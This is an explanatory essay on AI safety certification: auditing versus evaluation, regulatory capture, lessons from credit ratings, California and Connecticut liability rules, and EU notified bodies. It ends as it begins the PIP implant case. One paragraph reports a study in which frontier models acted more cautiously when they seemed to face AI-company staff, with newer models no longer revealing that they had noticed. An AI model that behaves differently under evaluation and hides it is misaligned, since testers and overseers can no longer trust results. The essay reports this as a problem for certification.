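# Who certifies that an AI system is safe, and the power that gives them

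## What it means to certify an AI system, and who does it now

Certifying an AI system means formally stating that it meets a set of criteria, so that other people can act on the statement without checking the system themselves. The certifier may be a company, a nonprofit or a government office. Its finding can affect whether a hospital buys the system, an insurer covers it, a court accepts that the developer took reasonable care, or a regulator allows it onto the market. Inspectors have long done this work for boilers, accountants for company accounts, rating agencies for bonds and aviation authorities for aircraft. Similar arrangements for the most capable AI systems are only now developing, and people disagree about who should certify them and how much should depend on the result.

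### The vocabulary

People often use auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and assurance as synonyms. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) criticizes this because people then can't tell from the term what a given exercise was for. The example of an imaginary developer makes the terms easier to tell apart.

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers medical questions. Testers ask it 500 questions about drug doses and find dangerous advice in 12 of the answers, or 2.4 percent. This kind of test is an evaluation, which produces a measurement but not a decision about whether anyone may use the product.

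Auditors then check the company against stated criteria, such as giving dangerous advice in fewer than 3 out of 100 answers and having a doctor review every complaint. They rerun part of the test, read the complaint files, interview staff and report how closely the company's practice meets the criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. It reserves "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true.

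A certifier, perhaps the same firm, then formally states that a named version of the chatbot meets the criteria on a named date. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a policy paper from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, defines certification similarly. The developer could still sell the chatbot without a certificate, though customers might go elsewhere. It would need a license only if the law forbade selling medical chatbots without permission. NTIA treats licensing as certification that has become mandatory before release.

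Accreditation is recognition by a higher body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, that a certifier is competent and independent. Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California will "certify" independent AI verifiers by 2028, which is accreditation in the terms above. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses "certification" for the qualifications of individual professionals.

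In the example, the testers reported the 12 bad answers as a rate. Based on that result, the auditors reported a pass, the certifier declared conformity and the licensing office gave permission to sell. None of them showed that 3 percent was a safe rate; whoever wrote the rule had decided that before the testing began.

### Who decides what

Four roles therefore stand behind any certificate, and each carries a different decision.

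| Role | Who might hold it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | A legislature, a standards committee, the developer itself | Which risks count, and how much of each is tolerable |
| Applying the criteria (the certifier) | An audit firm, a nonprofit, a public agency | Whether the evidence is good enough to issue, refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Authorizing the certifier | An accreditation body, a government department | Who may certify, and who loses that right |
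| Relying on the result (the relying party) | A customer, insurer, investor, court or regulator | What the certificate is worth |

The people who write the criteria can do much to determine which systems pass without examining any of them. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that different rulebooks cover and found that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI (roughly, systems within a year of the state of the art) leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot's role in a user's self-harm. The European Union's code of practice partly covers these harms. An auditor who correctly applied only the two state laws could pass a chatbot that did serious harm of this kind.

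The parties that rely on a certificate determine how much force a refusal has. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a study of lessons from financial regulation for AI, notes that a gatekeeper has the most leverage when the law requires its client to get its approval. If a regulator makes a voluntary certificate a condition of sale, the certificate becomes a license, even if the certifier's work stays the same.

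One organization can hold several of these roles. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which a developer's own teams first assess what a model can do, then how well its safeguards work, and outsiders confirm the results where appropriate. Assessors also vary in how independent they are. Groves and colleagues call an assessor a "third party" only if it has no contract with the company under assessment, and a "second party" if it does, though they concede that the distinction is less clear in practice. By this strict definition, an auditor hired by the developer is a second party, but most of the field and most legislation call such firms third parties.

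### Why relying parties need a certifier

A hospital that wants to buy the medical chatbot can try it for an afternoon, but it can't see how the developer trained the model, under what conditions the published tests were run, or whether the developer left out bad results. Publishing everything wouldn't fully solve this. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to keep some details confidential, such as how to defeat a safeguard, and that much of the rest means little to non-experts.

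The gap in knowledge also distorts the market. A careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for precautions, and buyers who can't tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more. Economists call this adverse selection. A certifier can address the problem because many buyers can rely on one inspection.

The traditional reason to trust a certifier, which Langenbucher traces through the literature on auditors and rating agencies, is its concern for its reputation. A certifier with many clients has more to lose from one exposed lie than it could gain from any one client's fee. This fails when outsiders can't observe a certifier's mistakes afterwards, or when a single client pays a large part of its income. It can also fail because a reputation for leniency attracts clients. The requirement of many clients looks especially hard to meet in frontier AI,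 where a certifier would have only a handful of potential customers.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), by contrast, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to produce evidence for later policy while the science is unsettled. The hospital gets more information to read, but no verdict on whether the system is safe.

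Accreditation exists because the hospital can't judge the certifier's competence any better than it can judge the chatbot's. The hospital must then trust whoever accredits the certifier, and in most industries the chain of accreditation ends with a government.

### Too weak toward the developer, or too strong toward everyone

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason not to be reassured by that. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries more often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas the common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public. States have powers that firms lack, above all the power to keep competitors out of a market. The gains from such a rule go to a few firms, each with enough at stake to organize and lobby. The costs are spread so thinly over millions of customers that hardly any of them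 find the rule worth fighting. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

The result is usually called capture, meaning that a regulator or certifier bends its decisions toward the interests of those it oversees, or of some of them against their rivals. Both forms are a concern in AI. A certifier might pass a bad system to keep a client, or it might apply rules so expensive that only established companies can comply. The startup advocacy group Engine was describing the second risk when it warned NTIA of a "regulatory moat". In the same consultation, OpenAI supported licensing for the most capable models, as Stigler would have expected of a market leader. But the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that sells no models, asked for something similar, so an incumbent's support for a rule doesn't by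 itself show that the rule serves incumbents.

Capture can happen without money or bad faith. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies alongside the staff. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The fear is that evaluators who work and socialize with the developers will find it hard to criticize them.

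Concentration of power is a different danger, because even a certifier wholly independent of industry can do harm when a developer it refuses has nowhere else to go. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a White House that vets models before release controls whether a company can earn revenue from them, and can ask for concessions in return for approval. The first concessions might concern safety, and later ones what a model may say. Others will find this prediction about American politics too gloomy, but it could happen wherever an official has wide discretion and a developer has no appeal.

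The obvious remedies for lenient certification and concentrated power conflict. Requiring developers to get a certificate from a single public body stops them from seeking out a lenient certifier, but it also gives that body a veto over the industry. Using many private certifiers weakens the veto but lets developers seek out a lenient one again. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight, partly to keep power over AI from being concentrated. Their argument deserves to be considered on its merits, though several of them work for organizations that test or certify products, which would get plenty of work under such a regime.

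A single decision can raise concerns about both blunt government power and capture by companies. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, the US Commerce Department required a license before Anthropic could provide them to any foreign person. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes a government using blunt emergency powers but considers capture the greater risk. Without a trusted process for testing claims about a model's safeguards, the government may act against one company on the word of another.

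### Why AI is harder to certify than a boiler or a bond

An inspector can fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its working limit and look for leaks. The steel will be the same the day after the test. A bond rating is more of a judgment, but it concerns a definite event, whether the issuer pays or defaults. After enough years, anyone can count how many top-rated bonds defaulted.

Developers keep adjusting an AI system's model and the software around it, and users keep finding new things to do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding that was accurate at first may become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without having outside assessors look again. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it is valid and expire when those conditions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full audits.

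The tests are immature as well. No standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what their makers intend. AI models, unlike boilers, can also behave differently depending on who seems to be inspecting them. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The average effects were small, so they hardly discredit testing as a whole. A bigger concern for certifiers is that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer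 do.

Any certificate issued today would depend partly on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

The hardest problem is defining "safe". People disagree about which risks to count, and even with a complete list, someone would have to choose a tolerable rate for each. At a million answers a day, the chatbot's 2.4 percent rate would mean 24,000 pieces of dangerous advice. Judging whether that is tolerable requires comparing it with what the same patients would have found on a search engine. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out by testing. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean run of 500 questions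 therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.6 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and even then only if the test questions resembled the ones that real users, including malicious ones, will ask.

A certifier who calls a system safe can mean only that it met certain criteria under certain conditions. Better tests would reduce uncertainty about how the system behaves, but someone would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

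### Who tests, audits and certifies in December 2026

Most of the activity is still evaluation. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test frontier models, as do nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, but developers decide whether to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to the American center, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. That center has since stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale.

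Most audits of AI developers have been promised but not yet done. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by December 31, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Illinois requires an audit by law, but Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession needed to carry it out does not exist. Established accounting firms and small specialists have begun selling AI audits, but mainly to check compliance with particular laws.

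Certification of frontier models is further off. California now has a legal framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, but its verifiers have yet to start work (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). In Europe, notified bodies, the organizations that member states designate to check products against EU law, have a role in checking some high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models are exempt from these checks, which interface, a think tank, finds hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement for outside checks on syringes and boilers.

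None of these testers, auditors or verifiers can block the release of a frontier model, but governments can. China's government decides which AI products its citizens may use. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US government's power is less clear. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, but the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models ten days later. By the end of that month, OpenAI had agreed under pressure from the administration to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration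 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because the administration has not published the framework and, as of October, it was unclear which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

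## What a certificate unlocks, and why that creates power

How much a certificate matters depends on who relies on it. Its effect can range from earning a developer a little extra trust to being a legal requirement for building or releasing a model. A certifier could therefore run the same tests on the same model in two countries and have a veto in one but hardly any influence in the other.

### From a seal to a permit

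The mildest effect of a certificate is on a developer's reputation. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private AI certifiers, proposes a voluntary "gold standard" seal that would give careful companies an advantage over competitors. A developer without the seal could still sell to anyone willing to buy without it.

Buyers can also require a certificate. If a chain of 200 hospitals buys only certified medical chatbots, a developer that fails certification loses the chain's business but keeps its other customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of a state bill, suggests that the trust of buyers, including government procurement officers, might be enough reward for getting certified.

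Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarizes a panel at the research organization RAND whose members thought insurers were well placed to demand documentation, testing and monitoring from AI companies. One of the four panelists was a vice president of an insurance trade association and had reason to be optimistic about insurers' role. Still, if hospitals buy only from insured suppliers, an insurer that requires a certificate can keep a developer without one from selling to hospitals almost as effectively as a ban would.

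A certificate also gives its holder a better position in court. Depending on the law, it might be evidence for a jury to weigh, or it might end the lawsuit.

A certifier has even more power when the law forbids sale without its certificate. The European Union has this rule for products that need outside approval before they can carry the CE marking. A developer who is refused can't sell the product anywhere in the EU, but can still sell it elsewhere.

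At its strongest, a certificate gives a developer permission to deploy a model, or even to train it. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that frontier models should go through mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be blocked or reversed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes the proposal at length. Requiring a certificate for training would go further, because a developer that failed to get one would have no new model even for its own use.

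A compulsory audit can still have mild consequences. Illinois requires the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings, and the state's attorney general can see the full report. But a bad report doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

### The price of a delay

Control over release is worth much more than an audit fee, as an invented example shows. Suppose a certifier charges $2 million to audit a new model that would bring in $5 million a day. The law forbids release without a certificate, and the certifier wants 60 more days of testing, which delays $300 million in sales. Many customers will wait, but suppose a third of those sales go to rivals for good, and half of each lost dollar would have been profit. The developer then loses $50 million in profit, 25 times the fee. Even a delay of two and a half days would cost it more than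 the audit.

Now suppose the developer can release the model without a certificate, and having one would raise sales by 1 percent. The same 60-day wait costs $3 million in sales and $1.5 million in profit, which is less than the fee. The developer would probably release the model without waiting for the certificate.

In the first case, the developer has good reason to give the certifier almost anything it asks for. The developer may fix a real fault quickly, as the law intends, but it may also give in to a pointless demand or pay extra for a certifier known for fast approvals. A cap on audit fees would not reduce the certifier's leverage. A second certifier that could approve the model within a week would cut the loss to about $6 million, but the developer might then choose it for its leniency.

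The delay could still be justified. The $50 million is a loss to the developer rather than to society, because rivals pick up the missing sales. If the extra testing prevented a disaster, it would be well worth the cost.

### How credit ratings acquired the force of law

Credit ratings are the best-documented case of lawmakers attaching legal consequences to a private opinion. Companies and governments borrow by issuing bonds, and a rating agency grades how likely they are to repay, usually from AAA down to D for default. John Moody published the first such grades, for railroad bonds, in 1909. At that point ratings had no legal force, and investors were free to ignore them.

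US regulators began to write ratings into their rules in the 1930s and did so much more from the mid-1970s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created a category of agencies called "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and only their ratings would count under its rules. Under one SEC rule, money market funds, which many savers use much like bank accounts, could buy only highly rated debt. An issuer without a high rating could not sell its debt to these funds, even if the funds' own analysts thought the issuer was sound.

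The law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, called the result a "regulatory license", meaning the valuable right that arises when a private body, rather than the regulator, determines what a legal rule will allow. He was trying to explain why rating agencies had become richer and more important since the mid-1970s even though, in his view, their ratings had become much less informative. The agencies had missed a string of defaults, and they often downgraded borrowers after the bad news was already public.

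His explanation was that issuers were paying for the legal effect. Once a rule requires a rating from a recognized agency, an issuer needs one whether or not any investor learns anything from it. Few agencies can supply it, so they can charge well. They also have less to fear from a reputation for poor work, since their customers can't do without them. In a statement to the SEC ten years later, Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, compared these ratings to a driver's license, a permit to take part in a regulated activity. (By then he was also helping investors with claims against the agencies.)

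The financial crisis seemed to prove him right. The three leading agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, had given favorable ratings to securities built from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. House prices stopped rising in mid-2006, many of the borrowers defaulted, and it became clear that the ratings were far too optimistic. Losses on the securities then helped turn a housing slump into the crisis of 2008. The think tank Demos notes that Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and that in five of those years it had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500.

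Partnoy's theory predicts high profits alongside bad ratings, but finding both doesn't prove it. A boom in mortgage securities would have enriched anyone who rated them, and three firms with little competition could have charged high prices for good work too. Ratings also appear to have carried information. In a study Partnoy cites, about 10 percent of bonds with Moody's top grade defaulted between 1900 and 1943, against more than 40 percent of those with the much lower grade of Ba. He replies that such correlations make ratings look more informative than they are, partly because a downgrade can itself hurt the borrower. When two agencies downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the carmaker's interest costs rose by $38 million a year.

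The economist Lawrence White (2009) testified to the Senate that because regulation had pushed everyone toward the same few credit rating agencies, those agencies' errors did far more damage than they would have if investors had relied on many sources. The same would apply to AI, even if its certifiers were honest and competent. If hospitals, insurers and courts all had to accept the same certificate, a single flaw in the certifier's tests could mislead them all at once.

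### Taking ratings back out of the rules

Partnoy proposed deleting ratings from the rules and using credit spreads instead. A credit spread is the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond rather than a safe government one, so it reflects what people with money at stake think of the borrower.

Congress adopted the first half of this idea in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the crisis. The act told federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. Finding substitutes was slow, and the SEC didn't take ratings out of its money market fund rule until 2015. Funds must now judge for themselves whether an investment carries minimal credit risk, though they may still consult ratings. Federal bank regulators replaced ratings with formulas and with country risk scores from the OECD, an organization of mostly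 rich countries. The instruction didn't cover state insurance regulators, who kept using ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold.

The act also did not remove ratings from private contracts. Partnoy had warned in 2009 that investment guidelines and loan documents depended on them too, and investors still use them widely. He thought this private reliance had spread from regulation, in which case it might fade with time. But investors may simply like having a common measure, even a mediocre one. Skeptics of his theory see the years since 2010 as a sign that legal recognition strengthened the agencies but was not the only source of their power, though the removal was too incomplete to be a good test.

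Undoing the same mistake in AI would probably be harder. Regulators who distrust a bond's rating can at least look at its market price, but there is no market price for the risk that a medical chatbot will kill a patient. An insurance premium comes closest, though insurers have few past losses from frontier AI to base one on. A government that made an AI certificate legally necessary and later lost faith in it might have nothing to replace it with.

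### Immunity, presumption and evidence

Lawmakers in California came close to creating a regulatory license for AI. As introduced in March 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers. Their certification of an AI model or application would have given defendants a defense against any lawsuit over injury or property damage the system caused, except for claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this near total immunity. It also recorded that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations were qualified. A few approved certifiers would have sold something of great legal value, much as the rating agencies did.

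The committee's staff illustrated the problem with an example in which a developer gets its driving software certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill as introduced, the pedestrian's family could not have held either company liable for carelessness.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, but the family could have overcome that presumption with evidence. The presumption covered only developers, so the fleet company would have lost its protection altogether. Legislators added the presumption and later struck it out, as successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

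The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit, and an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

Connecticut chose something similar for a pilot program. From October 2027, its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations, the private bodies that assess AI developers under such laws. According to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a company can show a court that one of them has verified its model, but only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. A company can't use the evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also can't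 use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

The pedestrian's family would fare very differently under these rules.

| Rule | What the certificate does in court | What the family can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as introduced, March 2025 | Defeats every claim except intentional misconduct | Recover nothing for carelessness, from either company |
| SB 813 with the presumption | Makes the court presume that the developer took due care | Sue both companies, and bring evidence against the presumption in the developer's case |
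| SB 813 as enacted, September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence | Sue both companies and argue that the audit proves little |
| Connecticut's pilot | Counts as evidence, within the approved scope | Sue both companies, and try to exclude the fleet company's evidence because it was reckless |

A presumption is much closer to ordinary evidence than to immunity, because the injured person in a normal negligence case already has to prove carelessness. A presumption that gives way to contrary evidence would mainly have hurt families with little evidence, such as those who couldn't find out how the developer had tested its software. It would also have done little to protect developers against claims that a product was defective, because California can hold manufacturers liable for defects however careful they were. Courts haven't settled how far that rule applies to AI software.

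### Would anyone volunteer without protection?

Supporters of legal protection point out that certification is voluntary in both states. A developer that volunteers must pay the certifier, open its records and risk an embarrassing result, while a competitor can skip all this and release sooner. Fathom therefore suggests that states could add protection from lawsuits to the commercial value of its seal. Some industry comments support this argument. After the protection was removed from SB 813, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). But TechNet had also opposed the earlier version, so a better incentive might not have won its support.

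Protecting certified developers from liability could also benefit the public. Most people would rather not be hit by a car than have a good claim against its owner. If certification prevented enough accidents, the public could be better off overall, even though some victims would lose their legal remedy. That depends on the certifier being strict and on developers staying careful once they have the certificate.

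The California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that they would. A developer that can't lose a negligence suit has little financial reason to go beyond the minimum or to keep looking for new dangers. A company using the model might avoid looking for faults, since knowing about one could make a later injury seem intentional.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and would lose work under an immunity, made an argument that I think is harder for supporters to answer.

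Courts can already count compliance with a good safety standard in a company's favor, so a careful developer with a meaningful certificate doesn't need a special law. If the standard is poor, victims shouldn't lose their claims because of it. A legal shield therefore adds the most protection when a certificate is least likely to persuade a jury. These are also the certificates a careless developer would most want to buy, which again raises Partnoy's worry that ratings can sell whether or not they inform anyone.

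Connecticut's version limits that danger, because a jury can discount a verification that looks lenient. No one knows yet whether such a modest benefit will attract developers. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and may examine industry participation. The program will be only 15 months old by then, so evaluators can count the developers that volunteered but will probably have few, if any, court judgments showing how much verification helped them.

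## Europe's notified bodies, from designation to certificate

Certification is optional for developers in California and Connecticut, but a company that wants to sell pacemakers in the European Union must first satisfy a private certifier that a member state has approved. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends this arrangement to some AI systems.

The act's requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs outside inspection, and others because they are meant for a use the act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or policing. Most of the listed uses do not need an outside certifier.

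### How a company becomes a notified body

Each member state names a public office as its notifying authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this authority as the one responsible for assessing, designating and monitoring certifiers. A company that wants to certify AI applies to this office. If the office approves the company, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which is where the term "notified body" comes from. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it has proved its competence in some other way.

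Accreditation comes from a different institution, the member state's single national accreditation body, which is a nonprofit with public authority. According to Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body, accreditation is the preferred proof of technical competence (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). An accredited company still can't issue certificates under the AI Act until a notifying authority has designated it.

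Article 31 sets the criteria for designation. A notified body must be independent of the developer whose system it assesses, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies* sets out. It must also be independent of the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't help design or market high-risk AI, or do other work that might compromise their judgment. Securiti's *Article 31* notes that this applies particularly to consultancy. The body also needs permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI and data, and normally liability insurance.

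Under these rules, a notified body can't advise a developer on how to pass an assessment, but it can charge the developer for deciding whether it has passed. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticized the act for entrusting assessments to private companies paid by the developers they assess.

A certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a hospital in Germany may rely on a body that Malta designated. If the body's work deteriorates, Malta's authority is supposed to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission must also investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*.

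### From application to certificate

A company that needs a certificate for a facial recognition system it has built applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another. The European Commission's *Annex VII* divides the rest of the procedure into two parts.

The body first examines the developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It then examines the technical documentation for the facial recognition system. Where relevant, it can get full access to the developer's training and testing data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests of its own. It can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

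If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate and can attach conditions to it. If not, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. A developer whose system fails because of its training data has to retrain it before applying again, which could cost far more than the assessment.

The certificate lasts up to four years for a system on the list of sensitive uses and up to five for AI in a regulated product. During that time the body periodically audits the quality system, and the developer must report any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer doesn't correct it in time, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. Developers can appeal. The body must also report refusals and withdrawals to its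 notifying authority, according to SpringLex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*.

The developer, not the notified body, then signs the declaration of compliance with EU law and attaches the CE marking to the system. The developer remains legally responsible for the product even after the notified body has approved it.

### Which developers may assess themselves

Article 43 sets out who assesses what. The table combines the version in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes lawmakers made in 2026.

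| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose developer has fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own "common specifications" | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometric system whose developer has not | A notified body |
| Other listed uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections | The developer |
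| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

Biometric systems here include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use such a system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the private notified body.

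Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A developer of a biometric system, such as a facial recognition company, can also check its own work without an outside assessor if it has applied standards covering all the requirements. If it skips part of a standard, or if the standards don't exist yet, it has to go to a notified body.

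Outside assessment is therefore compulsory when the certifier has the fewest agreed criteria to apply. One argument for this is that someone has to exercise judgment when there is no standard. As standards appear, more biometric developers will be able to avoid outside assessment. The first standard written for the act, on quality management, was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself for a facial recognition company to skip the notified body.

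A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own compliance, whether or not it follows any standard. It could hire an auditor to reassure customers, but the audit wouldn't produce a certificate under the act. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring software and the other listed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of certifiers is a legal reason to keep self-assessment. A developer can also conclude that its system's use is on the list but that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must then document that judgment and register the system.

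For AI in products, the act depends on product laws that mostly predate modern AI. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the law on the product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that AI can make a product more dangerous than it was when lawmakers decided it didn't need one. For instance, medical devices made to order for a single patient mostly need no outside assessment, even when they belong to a high-risk class. The same could be true of AI diagnostic software made for a single patient, though Jacobs and colleagues consider it a promising use of AI.

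Whether a product needs a certificate also depends on what its developer says it is for. If the company behind the medical chatbot from the first section markets it to doctors as a guide to treatment, European law will probably treat it as a medical device, and software of that kind usually needs a certificate from a notified body. If the company sells the same chatbot as a general assistant, it may not need one, even though people will ask it about drug doses.

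### What the 2026 amendments changed

Lawmakers amended the act before most of this took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

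Systems placed on the market before these dates can stay there without a certificate until their design changes significantly, and manufacturers can keep selling new units of the same model. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline, though those who update their systems often may not keep the exemption for long.

Other changes make it easier to become a notified body. A company seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can go through a single application and assessment, provided the product law has such a procedure. A body that already works under several product laws needs to apply only once, and its AI designation then covers all of them.

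Existing product certifiers can also assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, as long as an authority has already checked them against the main rules on independence and competence. They must apply for designation by January 28, 2028, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026. It would then end about six months before any product needs an AI assessment, so it would help only manufacturers who certify early. The operative article is less clear because it sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body with a pending application might argue that it can continue.

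The amendments close one gap that Jacobs and colleagues had identified. Many product laws allow assessments without an audit of the manufacturer's quality system, although that audit is central to the AI Act's own procedure. The amended Article 43 adds an assessment of that system and continuing surveillance. It also confirms that adding AI to a product doesn't force its manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law allows self-assessment based on standards and the manufacturer also follows standards for all the AI requirements. This part of the act no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

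A new provision, Article 75(1e), makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the assessment of some high-risk systems before they go on sale. These are systems that need outside assessment and either run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Most AI in regulated products falls outside the first category, so for companies like OpenAI the provision would mainly matter if they built a biometric system, such as an emotion recognition tool, on their own models.

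The Commission must entrust this testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, rather than have the AI Office do it. It can immediately take the work away from a body that does it badly. The developer applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. Under the ordinary procedure, the developer also chooses the body. Here the Commission seems to choose, although the regulation doesn't explain how.

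### The breast implants nobody tested

The best-known failure of a European notified body involved breast implants, not software. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone implants and sold them in dozens of countries. For years it filled most of them with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for use in the body. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

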